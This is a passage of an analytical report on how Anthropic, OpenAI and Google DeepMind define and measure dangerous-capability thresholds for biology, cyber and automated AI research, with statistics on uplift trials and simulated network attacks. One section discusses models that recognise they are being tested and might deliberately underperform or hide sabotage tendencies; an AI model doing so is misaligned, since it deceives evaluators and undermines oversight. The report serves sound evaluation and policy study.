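No company gives a number for "significantly" or "meaningful". Suppose 10 of 100 people complete a dangerous procedure without a model and 16 of another 100 complete it with one. An assessor could correctly call the help insignificant because 84 people still failed, or significant because successes rose by 60 per cent and each one might kill many people. A statistician might take "significant" to mean unlikely to be due to chance. In that sense, the result is not significant with 100 people in each group, but the same percentages would be significant with 1,000.

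OpenAI's wording is somewhat narrower than Anthropic's because the help must enable novices to create the threat. On a strict reading, this excludes a model that only saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway, whereas Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" could include such a model.

The companies' baselines differ too. Even if two companies agreed on the size of effect that matters, a model could cross the threshold when compared with no generative AI but not when compared with 2023 models, if those models had already improved novices' chances.

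OpenAI's 2021 baseline is close to a world without generative AI, since companies had not yet released the chatbots that most people now use. But language models existed in 2021, and OpenAI assumes "unlimited" access to that year's tools. Few novices had such access, so the assumption raises the baseline and lowers the measured uplift.

All three baselines are fixed, which prevents the risk creep that a moving baseline allows but makes them harder to reproduce over time. A tester can deny the comparison group access to current models, but cannot undo what its members have already learned from those models or remove the AI-written pages they find online. Anthropic states its 2023 baseline only for novel weapons, and only as an example. Its current text on known weapons gives none, although the Frontier Model Forum's survey found in 2025 that the company measured against 2023.

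The companies also differ widely on how much harm counts as severe. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions of people. OpenAI's general definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths, and California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", so it is unclear how many deaths would qualify. An attack that killed 500 people would be large enough for California's definition but too small for OpenAI's definition or Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold.

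Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving as examples existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. A developer can thus use the same term for very different amounts of harm in its voluntary policy and its legal filings.

### Cyber thresholds

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber ability is the most concrete in the table. A model meets it if it can find and build working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

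OpenAI first applied this wording in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

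OpenAI's own explanation shows that even this wording can be read in more than one way. The formal threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) summarised it as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that a person corrects twice during an attack would fit the summary but perhaps not the threshold. The expert-led tests that OpenAI described involved one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Both are important targets, but it is unclear whether two systems count as "many", and OpenAI did not specify which of the two conditions Astra had met.

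In this case OpenAI took the cautious reading. Once it could not rule out the Critical level, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, it had read an unclear passage as requiring fewer safeguards. A vague threshold can therefore be applied strictly or loosely, and the result depends more on who applies it.

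The meaning of "hardened" will also change. As defenders use AI to find and repair flaws, a system that counted as well defended in 2025 may look weak by 2027. A model would then have to be more capable to meet a threshold with the same wording. This could be sensible if the threshold is meant to track danger to real systems, but it makes results from different years hard to compare.

Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is much less specific. It doesn't specify the attacker or the target, and "sufficient" uplift means whatever amount produces additional expected harm at severe scale. To judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, a reader has to estimate that harm.

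Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that might carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A model skilled at hacking could contribute to the sabotage risk, but the policy describes no level of cyber ability that triggers a duty by itself. Anthropic controls cyber misuse through its usage policy and technical filters, which it has extended to new ways of breaking common encryption, according to *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*. These controls may be as strong as OpenAI's. But outsiders cannot point, as they could with Astra, to a level of cyber ability that the company promised in advance to treat as dangerous.

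### What a model can do and the harm it adds

Some thresholds describe what a model can do, as OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold does, while others concern the harm a model adds. Google DeepMind's thresholds are of the second kind, even though the company calls them "critical capability levels". OpenAI's High threshold for biology falls between the two, because it compares people with and without the model but does not require an estimate of how many would attempt an attack.

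A simple formula shows what is needed to estimate added harm:

added expected harm per year = *n* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

*n* is the number of attempts each year, *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model, *p*₀ is the chance without it, and *H* is the harm from one success. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 3 per cent, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. With ten attempts a year, the model adds 10 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. With one attempt every ten years, it adds 20 a year. The model has the same ability in both cases, but one company could reasonably call the harm severe and another could disagree.

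A threshold on ability needs only *p*₁, or *p*₁ and *p*₀ if it has a baseline. Testers with access to the model can study these, but they cannot observe how many people will try to build a weapon next year. A threshold on ability leaves such facts out, so it can be too strict. A threshold on added harm includes them, but it relies on estimates that outsiders will find difficult to check.

Anthropic defines the trigger by a model's ability and the response by added harm. Once a model can significantly help people build known weapons, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using or stealing the model. An assessor has to interpret "significantly" in both the trigger and the response.

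### How the threshold for novel weapons failed

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 because the old one did not separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, obtain and deploy chemical or biological weapons. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

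In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released earlier in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met this wording if read literally. The comparison with COVID-19 describes the weapon and places no condition on how much of the work the model does. A team of experts designing such a weapon would have to read papers, write software and analyse data. A good general-purpose model can help significantly with all of these, as it would help a team designing a vaccine. The old text also had no baseline, so help the team could have got from an older model still counted.

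A company in this position can treat all such models as having crossed the threshold, interpret the threshold's wording according to its purpose, or change the wording. Anthropic replaced the wording in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on 26 May, "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of how a particular harm could come about.

| | Old wording | Wording since version 3.3 |
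|---|---|---|
| Who is helped | "Threat actors", for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What the model contributes | Significant help | A substitute for scarce expertise, sufficient for design and deployment from start to finish |
| Baseline | None | What would "otherwise" require one of a small number of leading specialists, for example with only the AI models of 2023 |
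| Scale of harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new wording removes the ambiguity that caused the failure. Routine help with papers or software no longer counts, because the team must be able to complete the whole project without recruiting the specialist it would otherwise need. The text also now includes a baseline and puts the number of such specialists roughly in the hundreds. An assessor can ask a fairly definite question: could this team, using this model, do what it previously needed one of those specialists to do?

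"Functionally substitute" also leaves open how reliable the model must be. If the team would succeed one time in three with a specialist and one time in ten with the model, assessors could disagree about whether the model is a substitute. The text does not define "novel" either, so it is unclear how much someone would have to modify a known pathogen for it to count. It also refers to expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" but gives 2023 as an example of a baseline. If AI models had already removed much of that barrier by 2026, a literal reader might conclude that a lack of expertise was no longer the primary barrier and that the threshold could not apply. That reading would defeat the threshold's purpose, but the old threshold also failed when read literally.

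The revised threshold covers more weapons, because a weapon now need only match COVID-19 in its consequences. But the model must now replace the specialist. A model that did 70 per cent of the specialist's work would probably have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one, though it could still shorten a weapons programme by years.

A critic could therefore suspect Anthropic of moving the threshold because its models were getting close to it. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic rewrote a threshold that it must itself obey. The company has since found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 fall below the novel-weapons threshold. But the old text could not have been a useful limit, because it covered many models that nobody thought could replace a weapons expert. Anthropic could have answered the criticism better by adding an intermediate threshold for models that do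 most of a specialist's work. The policy would then also have continued to cover partial help to expert teams.

### How the frameworks compare

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the published policies of a dozen companies and groups quotations from them by subject. The common elements include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting development or deployment, thorough elicitation of model capabilities, the timing of tests, and arrangements for accountability and policy updates.

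METR's comparison shows that companies have settled on a similar structure, but it does not measure how precise each element is. A policy that mentions "severe scale" and one that specifies unlimited access to the tools of 2021 both have a capability threshold. If legislators required only that a framework contain each common element, as SB 53 does with its list of ten topics, both policies would meet the requirement.

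*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on established risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The best framework scored 35 per cent and the worst 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent.

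These scores show that a framework can include the common elements and still leave out most of the detail. They are weaker evidence about safety itself. The assessors chose criteria drawn from older industries, and these criteria favor numerical limits that frontier developers may not yet have the data to set. A company could also score well while ignoring its framework, or score poorly because it never wrote down the careful precautions it takes. The scoring predates the third version of Anthropic's policy, which moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards published arguments about risk.

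Still, missing data cannot explain every gap. A company does not need accident statistics to specify which people it has in mind, which year's tools it uses as a baseline or how many deaths it considers severe. The three companies' frameworks differ on these points, and each specifies at least one that another leaves open.

### The case for loose wording

Anthropic's early experience is the best evidence for wording requirements flexibly. Its first policy set exact requirements, and in 2024 Anthropic reviewed its compliance. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline because staff were improving their elicitation. It had replaced some of the policy's tasks with others it considered better evidence. It had also promised a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the threshold, but in one area its tests were not designed to establish that margin,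 and its methods could not measure it with confidence.

The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. It extended the interval between tests to six months and stopped asking its board to approve particular tests in advance, because the most accurate tests changed too often. Developers now had to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold.

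A precisely worded threshold can also require safeguards for the wrong ability. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had described, did not justify them, and treated it instead as a sign that a model needed further testing. A law with the same trigger would have kept requiring the safeguards until the legislature amended it.

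Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who worked with METR on the original idea for such policies, makes a different argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. One of his goals was to make companies move urgently on safety by setting a standard they would be embarrassed to miss. He argues that a commitment can do this without being "ironclad". If he is right, a threshold that everyone roughly understands may be enough to get engineers working on safeguards two years before a model needs them.

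But a company can be embarrassed only if someone can tell that it fell short. Anthropic's policy set a deadline, so the company could report that its tests were three days late. If the policy had required tests "at suitable intervals", Anthropic would have had nothing to report. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports leaving room for exceptions more than it supports describing the threshold vaguely.

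Most of Anthropic's difficulties also concerned tests and margins, which are separate from the description of the danger. A company can specify the person, the task, the baseline and the scale of harm without deciding which biology test it will use in two years. The 2026 revision of the novel-weapons threshold specified much of this without naming a test.

A company can also revise its thresholds often instead of wording them loosely. Anthropic amended its policy four times between April and July 2026, and published each new version with a list of changes. Three of those versions changed the wording of a threshold, and Anthropic changed the one for automated AI research twice. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, without needing the agreement of any outside body.

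Anthropic acknowledges that the main drawback of flexibility is that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It recommends that third parties decide which developers must present a safety argument and whether the argument is adequate. Each company currently decides for itself what words like "significantly" mean. Under Anthropic's proposal, the vagueness of such words would matter less, because the same assessors could apply them to every company and build up a record of decisions.

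## Can a test show that a model has crossed a threshold?

A test can show that a model completed certain tasks under certain conditions. But most thresholds concern what people could do with the model in the real world, so someone has to judge how well the test result predicts that. Companies have often had to make this judgement about biology and cybersecurity while the evidence was unclear.

### From a threshold to a verdict

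A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background. Testers begin with a threat model, such as a novice who tries to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They cannot let anyone attempt the real task, so they choose a proxy that needs similar skills, such as answering questions about laboratory problems or producing a harmless virus. Then they try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, which is called elicitation. They run the task, record a score and compare it with a pass mark. Finally, the company or a regulator decides whether the score and any other evidence show that the model has crossed the threshold.

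A mistake at any step can lead to the wrong verdict. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that company thresholds for cyber risk typically lack grounding in specific threat models, so testers have to choose the attacker and the target themselves. The proxy task may leave out the hardest part of the real one. The pass mark can also be hard to justify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory problems, while virologists answered 22.1 per cent correctly in their own areas of expertise. If the pass mark is "as good as an expert", the model passed easily, but its score does not show whether a novice could use its answers.

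### What a pass and a failure can prove

Easy tests are better at showing that a model is not dangerous than at showing that it is. A model that cannot answer basic virology questions, even after good elicitation, probably cannot guide a novice through making a virus, but a model that can answer them has shown only one of the many abilities it would need.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose assessors think a model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. They expect 98 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of harmless ones to pass a certain exam.

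P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.90) ≈ 21%

P(dangerous, given a failure) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10) ≈ 5%

A pass barely changes the assessors' estimate, while a failure cuts it to a quarter of its previous value. Poor elicitation makes a failure less informative too. If clumsy prompting meant that only 70 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of harmless ones passed, a failure would lower the estimate only to about 16 per cent.

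Until recently, according to METR (2026), companies could use below-expert scores on biology exams to help rule out risks. OpenAI's o3 then outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, and the leading models now beat experts on most such exams. A test that could show a model is dangerous would have to resemble the real task much more closely, which makes it slower, more expensive and harder to run safely.

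### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its biological threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), one reason for the precaution was that the company's own small trials had found notable gains for novices on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology, also as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm.

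Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Both companies responded by reversing the burden of proof, applying the safeguards to a model unless they could show that it did not need them. This makes the written threshold less important than the evidence a company would accept as ruling out danger, which the frameworks describe only loosely.

This approach is workable when the safeguards are not too burdensome. Anthropic found that it could introduce these safeguards on its own with a reasonable burden, but it warns that this may not be true of more demanding levels. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, which a company can tolerate. A company would find it much harder to act on "we could not rule it out" if the required response were to stop developing the model, particularly while competitors carried on.

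### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some novices an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Three recent trials did this.

| | Active Site | Los Alamos | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Laboratory | Computer |
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; later GPT-5 | ChatGPT o1 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
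| Result | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without | 3 of 5 succeeded with AI, 1 of 5 without, on the first attempt | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times higher with AI |
| 95% interval | Ratio of success rates: 0.24 to 2.62 | With AI: 23% to 88%; without: 4% to 62% | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Published | February 2026 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Age of main models by then | About six to eleven months | About a year | About nine months to a year |

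*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, run by the non-profit Active Site. Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the models' safety classifiers were off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

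The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The interval for the ratio is wide enough that the success rate with AI could be a quarter of the rate without it, or two and a half times that rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Its designers had assumed success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The survey's forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula,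 a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

Other results tended to favour the group with AI. In that group, 69 per cent of people grew the cells successfully, against 55 per cent in the other group, and more people reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The team also analysed all the tasks together, which it had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

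One assessor applying the phrase "significantly help" could cite the main result as evidence that the models had not crossed the threshold, while another could cite the combined estimate as evidence that they might have. Choosing a numerical cutoff beforehand would have settled part of this dispute. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of an effect that would change the policy picture. In the main result, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The trial would therefore have shown that these models, when used by these participants, fell short of a 15-point cutoff, but not whether they reached a 5-point one.

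Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND later re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models had often given bad advice about which pieces of DNA to combine, a choice that needs a computer but no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 made their final attempt with a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. People who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with good advice. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that a lack of hands-on skill held novices back. It also found that models from 2026 no longer made several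 of the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when the work took place entirely on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions, and 47 with technical backgrounds worked on programming tasks, some lasting up to 13 hours. AI access multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 51 per cent. On three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

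The manual skill that laboratory work demands may not always limit what a novice can do with AI's help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model wrote a procedure for joining pieces of DNA and ran it on a laboratory robot. A novice with access to such equipment would need less manual skill than the participants in the Active Site trial did.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the small Los Alamos trial, in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The results favoured AI, but a gap at least as large would occur about a quarter of the time if AI had no effect. The researchers think formal significance tests make little sense for such trials, because people and circumstances vary too much, and would rather record how AI helps at each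 stage. That record would be more useful to someone designing safeguards than to a regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer.

All these trials lag behind the models. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and that setting it up took four people more than a year. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Money is less of an obstacle, because the trial cost $1.9 million, which is less than the cost of one well-known set of biology questions.

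### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber tests avoid several of these difficulties. Testers can have every new model attempt the same attack, without recruiting novices or waiting for cells to grow. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on this network, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

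In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulated network, in 3 of 10 attempts.

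The simulation is still only a proxy. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. OpenAI's thresholds refer to "hardened" targets, so a model could complete the simulated attack and still be below them. Failing the simulation is more informative than completing it, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, consider the simulation the best public proxy for the abilities that cyber thresholds describe, though not a direct measure of how often real attacks would succeed.

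### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's success rate. By a common method, the Wilson interval, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 60 per cent, and 6 in 10 with about 31 to 83 per cent, so the ranges overlap a great deal. If GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, Mythos Preview would get at least six of the nine about 18 per cent of the time.

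A result of zero successes can be misleading too. A model that truly succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing all ten. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. Even a rate that low could matter, because an attacker can keep trying. Over 20 independent attempts, this model would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

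Under one possible rule, a model would cross the threshold if its true success rate were above 20 per cent. GPT-5.5's interval of 11 to 60 per cent includes that figure. If the rule required safeguards only when the whole interval was above 20 per cent, the newer Mythos Preview would need them and GPT-5.5 would not. If it required them unless the whole interval was below 20 per cent, both models would need them. So would a model that failed all ten attempts, because its interval would reach 28 per cent. A model would have to fail 16 attempts in a row to bring the upper limit below 20 per cent.

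The drafter therefore has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, a choice that matters as much as the pass mark in borderline cases. More attempts reduce the doubt. Under a simpler rule with a pass mark of half the attempts, a model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would wrongly pass about 37 per cent of the time with 10 attempts, but only about 3 per cent of the time with 100.

### How the budget changes the score

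A model's score also depends on how long testers let it work. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expects it would have done better with more tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect across seven sets of tasks. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On a set of medical questions, a far larger increase added almost nothing. All ten models tested on a suite of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models usually achieved more at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the latest models can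 do.

Feedback also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, letting models submit repeated answers raised their scores by 9 points when they weren't told whether an answer was right, and by 25 points when they were. Which condition is realistic depends on the threat. A hacker usually learns at once whether a break-in worked, but someone making a pathogen might not find out for weeks.

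No single token budget suits every purpose. AISI limits some of its narrower cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates the models' ability. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. Results with a large budget show what a well-funded attacker might achieve, while results with a small one show what almost anyone could.

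A threshold that relies on a test like this has to fix at least the following:

- the version of the model, since a newer version of Mythos Preview scored twice as many successes under the same name
- the token budget, the tools and the software that connects them to the model
- the feedback the model receives and any human help
- the defences on the target
- the number of attempts, the pass mark and who benefits from doubt

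Developers could still train a model on tasks very similar to a published test, or the test could become too easy. A law or policy can deal with both problems by giving a named body the power to replace the test while the description of the danger stays the same.

### Two launches in April 2026

Companies sometimes act before any threshold requires it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to a group of defensive partners under Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required the restriction. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version of the policy had put off deciding on one, and the February 2026 version dropped the cyber category. In May the company still held that the model was too powerful for general release (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly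 in new AISI tests*).

OpenAI, which did have cyber thresholds, launched GPT-5.5 for general use in the same month. Epoch AI reports that sceptics argue Anthropic must have exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. The AISI results give this argument some support, because the April version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each finished the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

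But two models can score the same on one simulation without being equally dangerous. The simulated network does not measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in critical software, which Anthropic launched its initiative to secure. A few weeks without an incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare event, especially if OpenAI's safeguards were working. The public evidence does not show whether Anthropic was too cautious or OpenAI was not cautious enough.

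Anthropic's restriction shows that a company can respond to danger without a written threshold, but if Anthropic had chosen a general release, nobody could have used its policy to hold it accountable.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed testing rules

The lapses that led Anthropic to loosen its testing rules in October 2024 had different causes. The sixfold safety margin was the hardest rule to apply, because testers had to predict what a much larger model could do. Anthropic relied on rough predictions. It considered the risk small while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need numerical predictions later.

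The simulated network helps explain why such predictions are difficult. If an attack has 32 steps and every step must succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. A model that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time finishes 19 per cent of its attempts (0.95³²). At 98 per cent, it finishes 52 per cent. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the arithmetic shows how a small improvement at each step can nearly triple the completion rate that a threshold depends on.

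Under the three-month deadline, testers had to choose between finishing on time and running a better test. The six-month interval that replaced it gives them more time for careful work, but a model can also improve more, through new tools or training, before anyone tests it again.

Anthropic's review also found that some tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques. Testers had not let the model reason step by step before answering, or had not taken the best of several attempts. A rule about effort alone might not have prevented this, because testers required to use, say, 1 per cent of a model's training compute on elicitation could do so with a poor method. The missing techniques would have needed no extra training. A better rule would name a minimum set of techniques and require testers to try to beat their own best result. Compliance with the second part is a matter of judgement, but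 an outside expert could check it by trying to get a higher score.

### Models that recognise tests

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can detect that it is being tested. Tests often have features that give them away, such as unusually tidy instructions, invented company names or a target with no real users. A model that detects them may behave differently than in ordinary use, and one that had learned to avoid restrictions might deliberately do badly.

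This makes a dangerous model more likely to fail, so by Bayes' rule a failure is weaker evidence of safety. A success keeps most of its value as evidence, because a model cannot complete a 32-step attack by pretending to be able to. Recognition therefore mainly weakens the kind of result that testers have found most useful, a failure that rules out danger.

The problem is worse for tests of how a model tends to behave. In a test for whether a model would sabotage its user's work, good behaviour is weak evidence of how the model would behave when it detects no sign of being watched, if the test is obvious. The problem affects trials with human participants less, because people ask the model for help with laboratory work much as they would in ordinary use.

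Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, train a model to do its best on similar tasks, or look for signs in its reasoning that it suspects a test. Each of these makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but they still could. If a rule lets a company conclude that a model isn't dangerous because it failed a test, the rule should therefore also require evidence that the model was trying.

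### The case that measurement is improving

The methods described here are much better than those available when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023. Testers have moved from exam questions to long tasks that resemble real attacks. Counting the steps a model completes, as AISI does, shows progress before the model can finish any task, which a pass-or-fail score would miss. The Active Site trial measured how often novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about, and designers of the next trial can use that figure to decide how many participants they need. METR reports that the surprising result also led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Even an inconclusive trial can therefore inform decisions.

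METR proposes running laboratory trials about every six months, with several models in each. Adding a model costs little once the participants are in place. Companies would keep using quick tests for individual releases, and the trials would show whether those tests still tracked real ability. AISI is building simulated networks with active monitoring and defenders, so that a completed attack would be better evidence of what a model can do against hardened targets.

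New tests may still become too easy before anyone can write them into rules. Even with the low token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite on every attempt. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the task length at which models begin to fail. Anyone who writes a particular test into a threshold should expect to replace the test within a year or two.

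METR's schedule also depends on being able to tighten safeguards after release. If a trial finds a danger four months after launch, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters or restrict access. It cannot do that for a model whose weights have been publicly downloadable, so such a model would need the slower evidence before release. Trials with novices are of limited help for Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, which concerns well-resourced teams. Researchers would have to recruit groups of experts and decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved, without creating a dangerous design.

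## Can a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research be measured?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who develop AI. Faster research could bring every other danger sooner, even though it does no harm by itself. Suppose a company needs 18 months to build a safeguard against an ability that its models will reach in two years. If the models improve twice as fast, they reach it in one year and the safeguard is six months late. Anterola and colleagues add that new models might become harder to understand, which would make developers more likely to lose control of them.

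This threshold is harder to measure than those for biology and cybersecurity because it concerns a rate of progress. An assessor needs a way to measure progress, a normal rate for comparison, and an estimate of how fast the company would have moved without AI. The leading developers all use AI in their research now, so nobody can observe how fast they would move without it.

### Anthropic's changing definition

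Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and has reworded it several times since.

| Date | What a model or the company had to reach |
|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely |
| March 2025, higher level | One year's growth in "effective training compute" equals two years at the 2018–2024 average |
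| February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| April 2026 | Overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| July 2026 | They improve twice as fast as that, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress seen without such help |

Effective compute combines the calculations used in training with the gains from better methods. A new method that produces the same model with a third of the calculations triples effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which kept both levels from March 2025, put normal growth at about 35-fold a year. Anthropic multiplied three estimates to get this figure: 4.2 for more computing, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years' normal growth in one year would therefore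 be 35²-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

Squaring the yearly figure also magnifies any error in it. Anthropic described the last of its three estimates as informal. If the true value was 2 rather than 3, the yearly growth needed to cross the threshold would fall from about 1,200-fold to about 550-fold.

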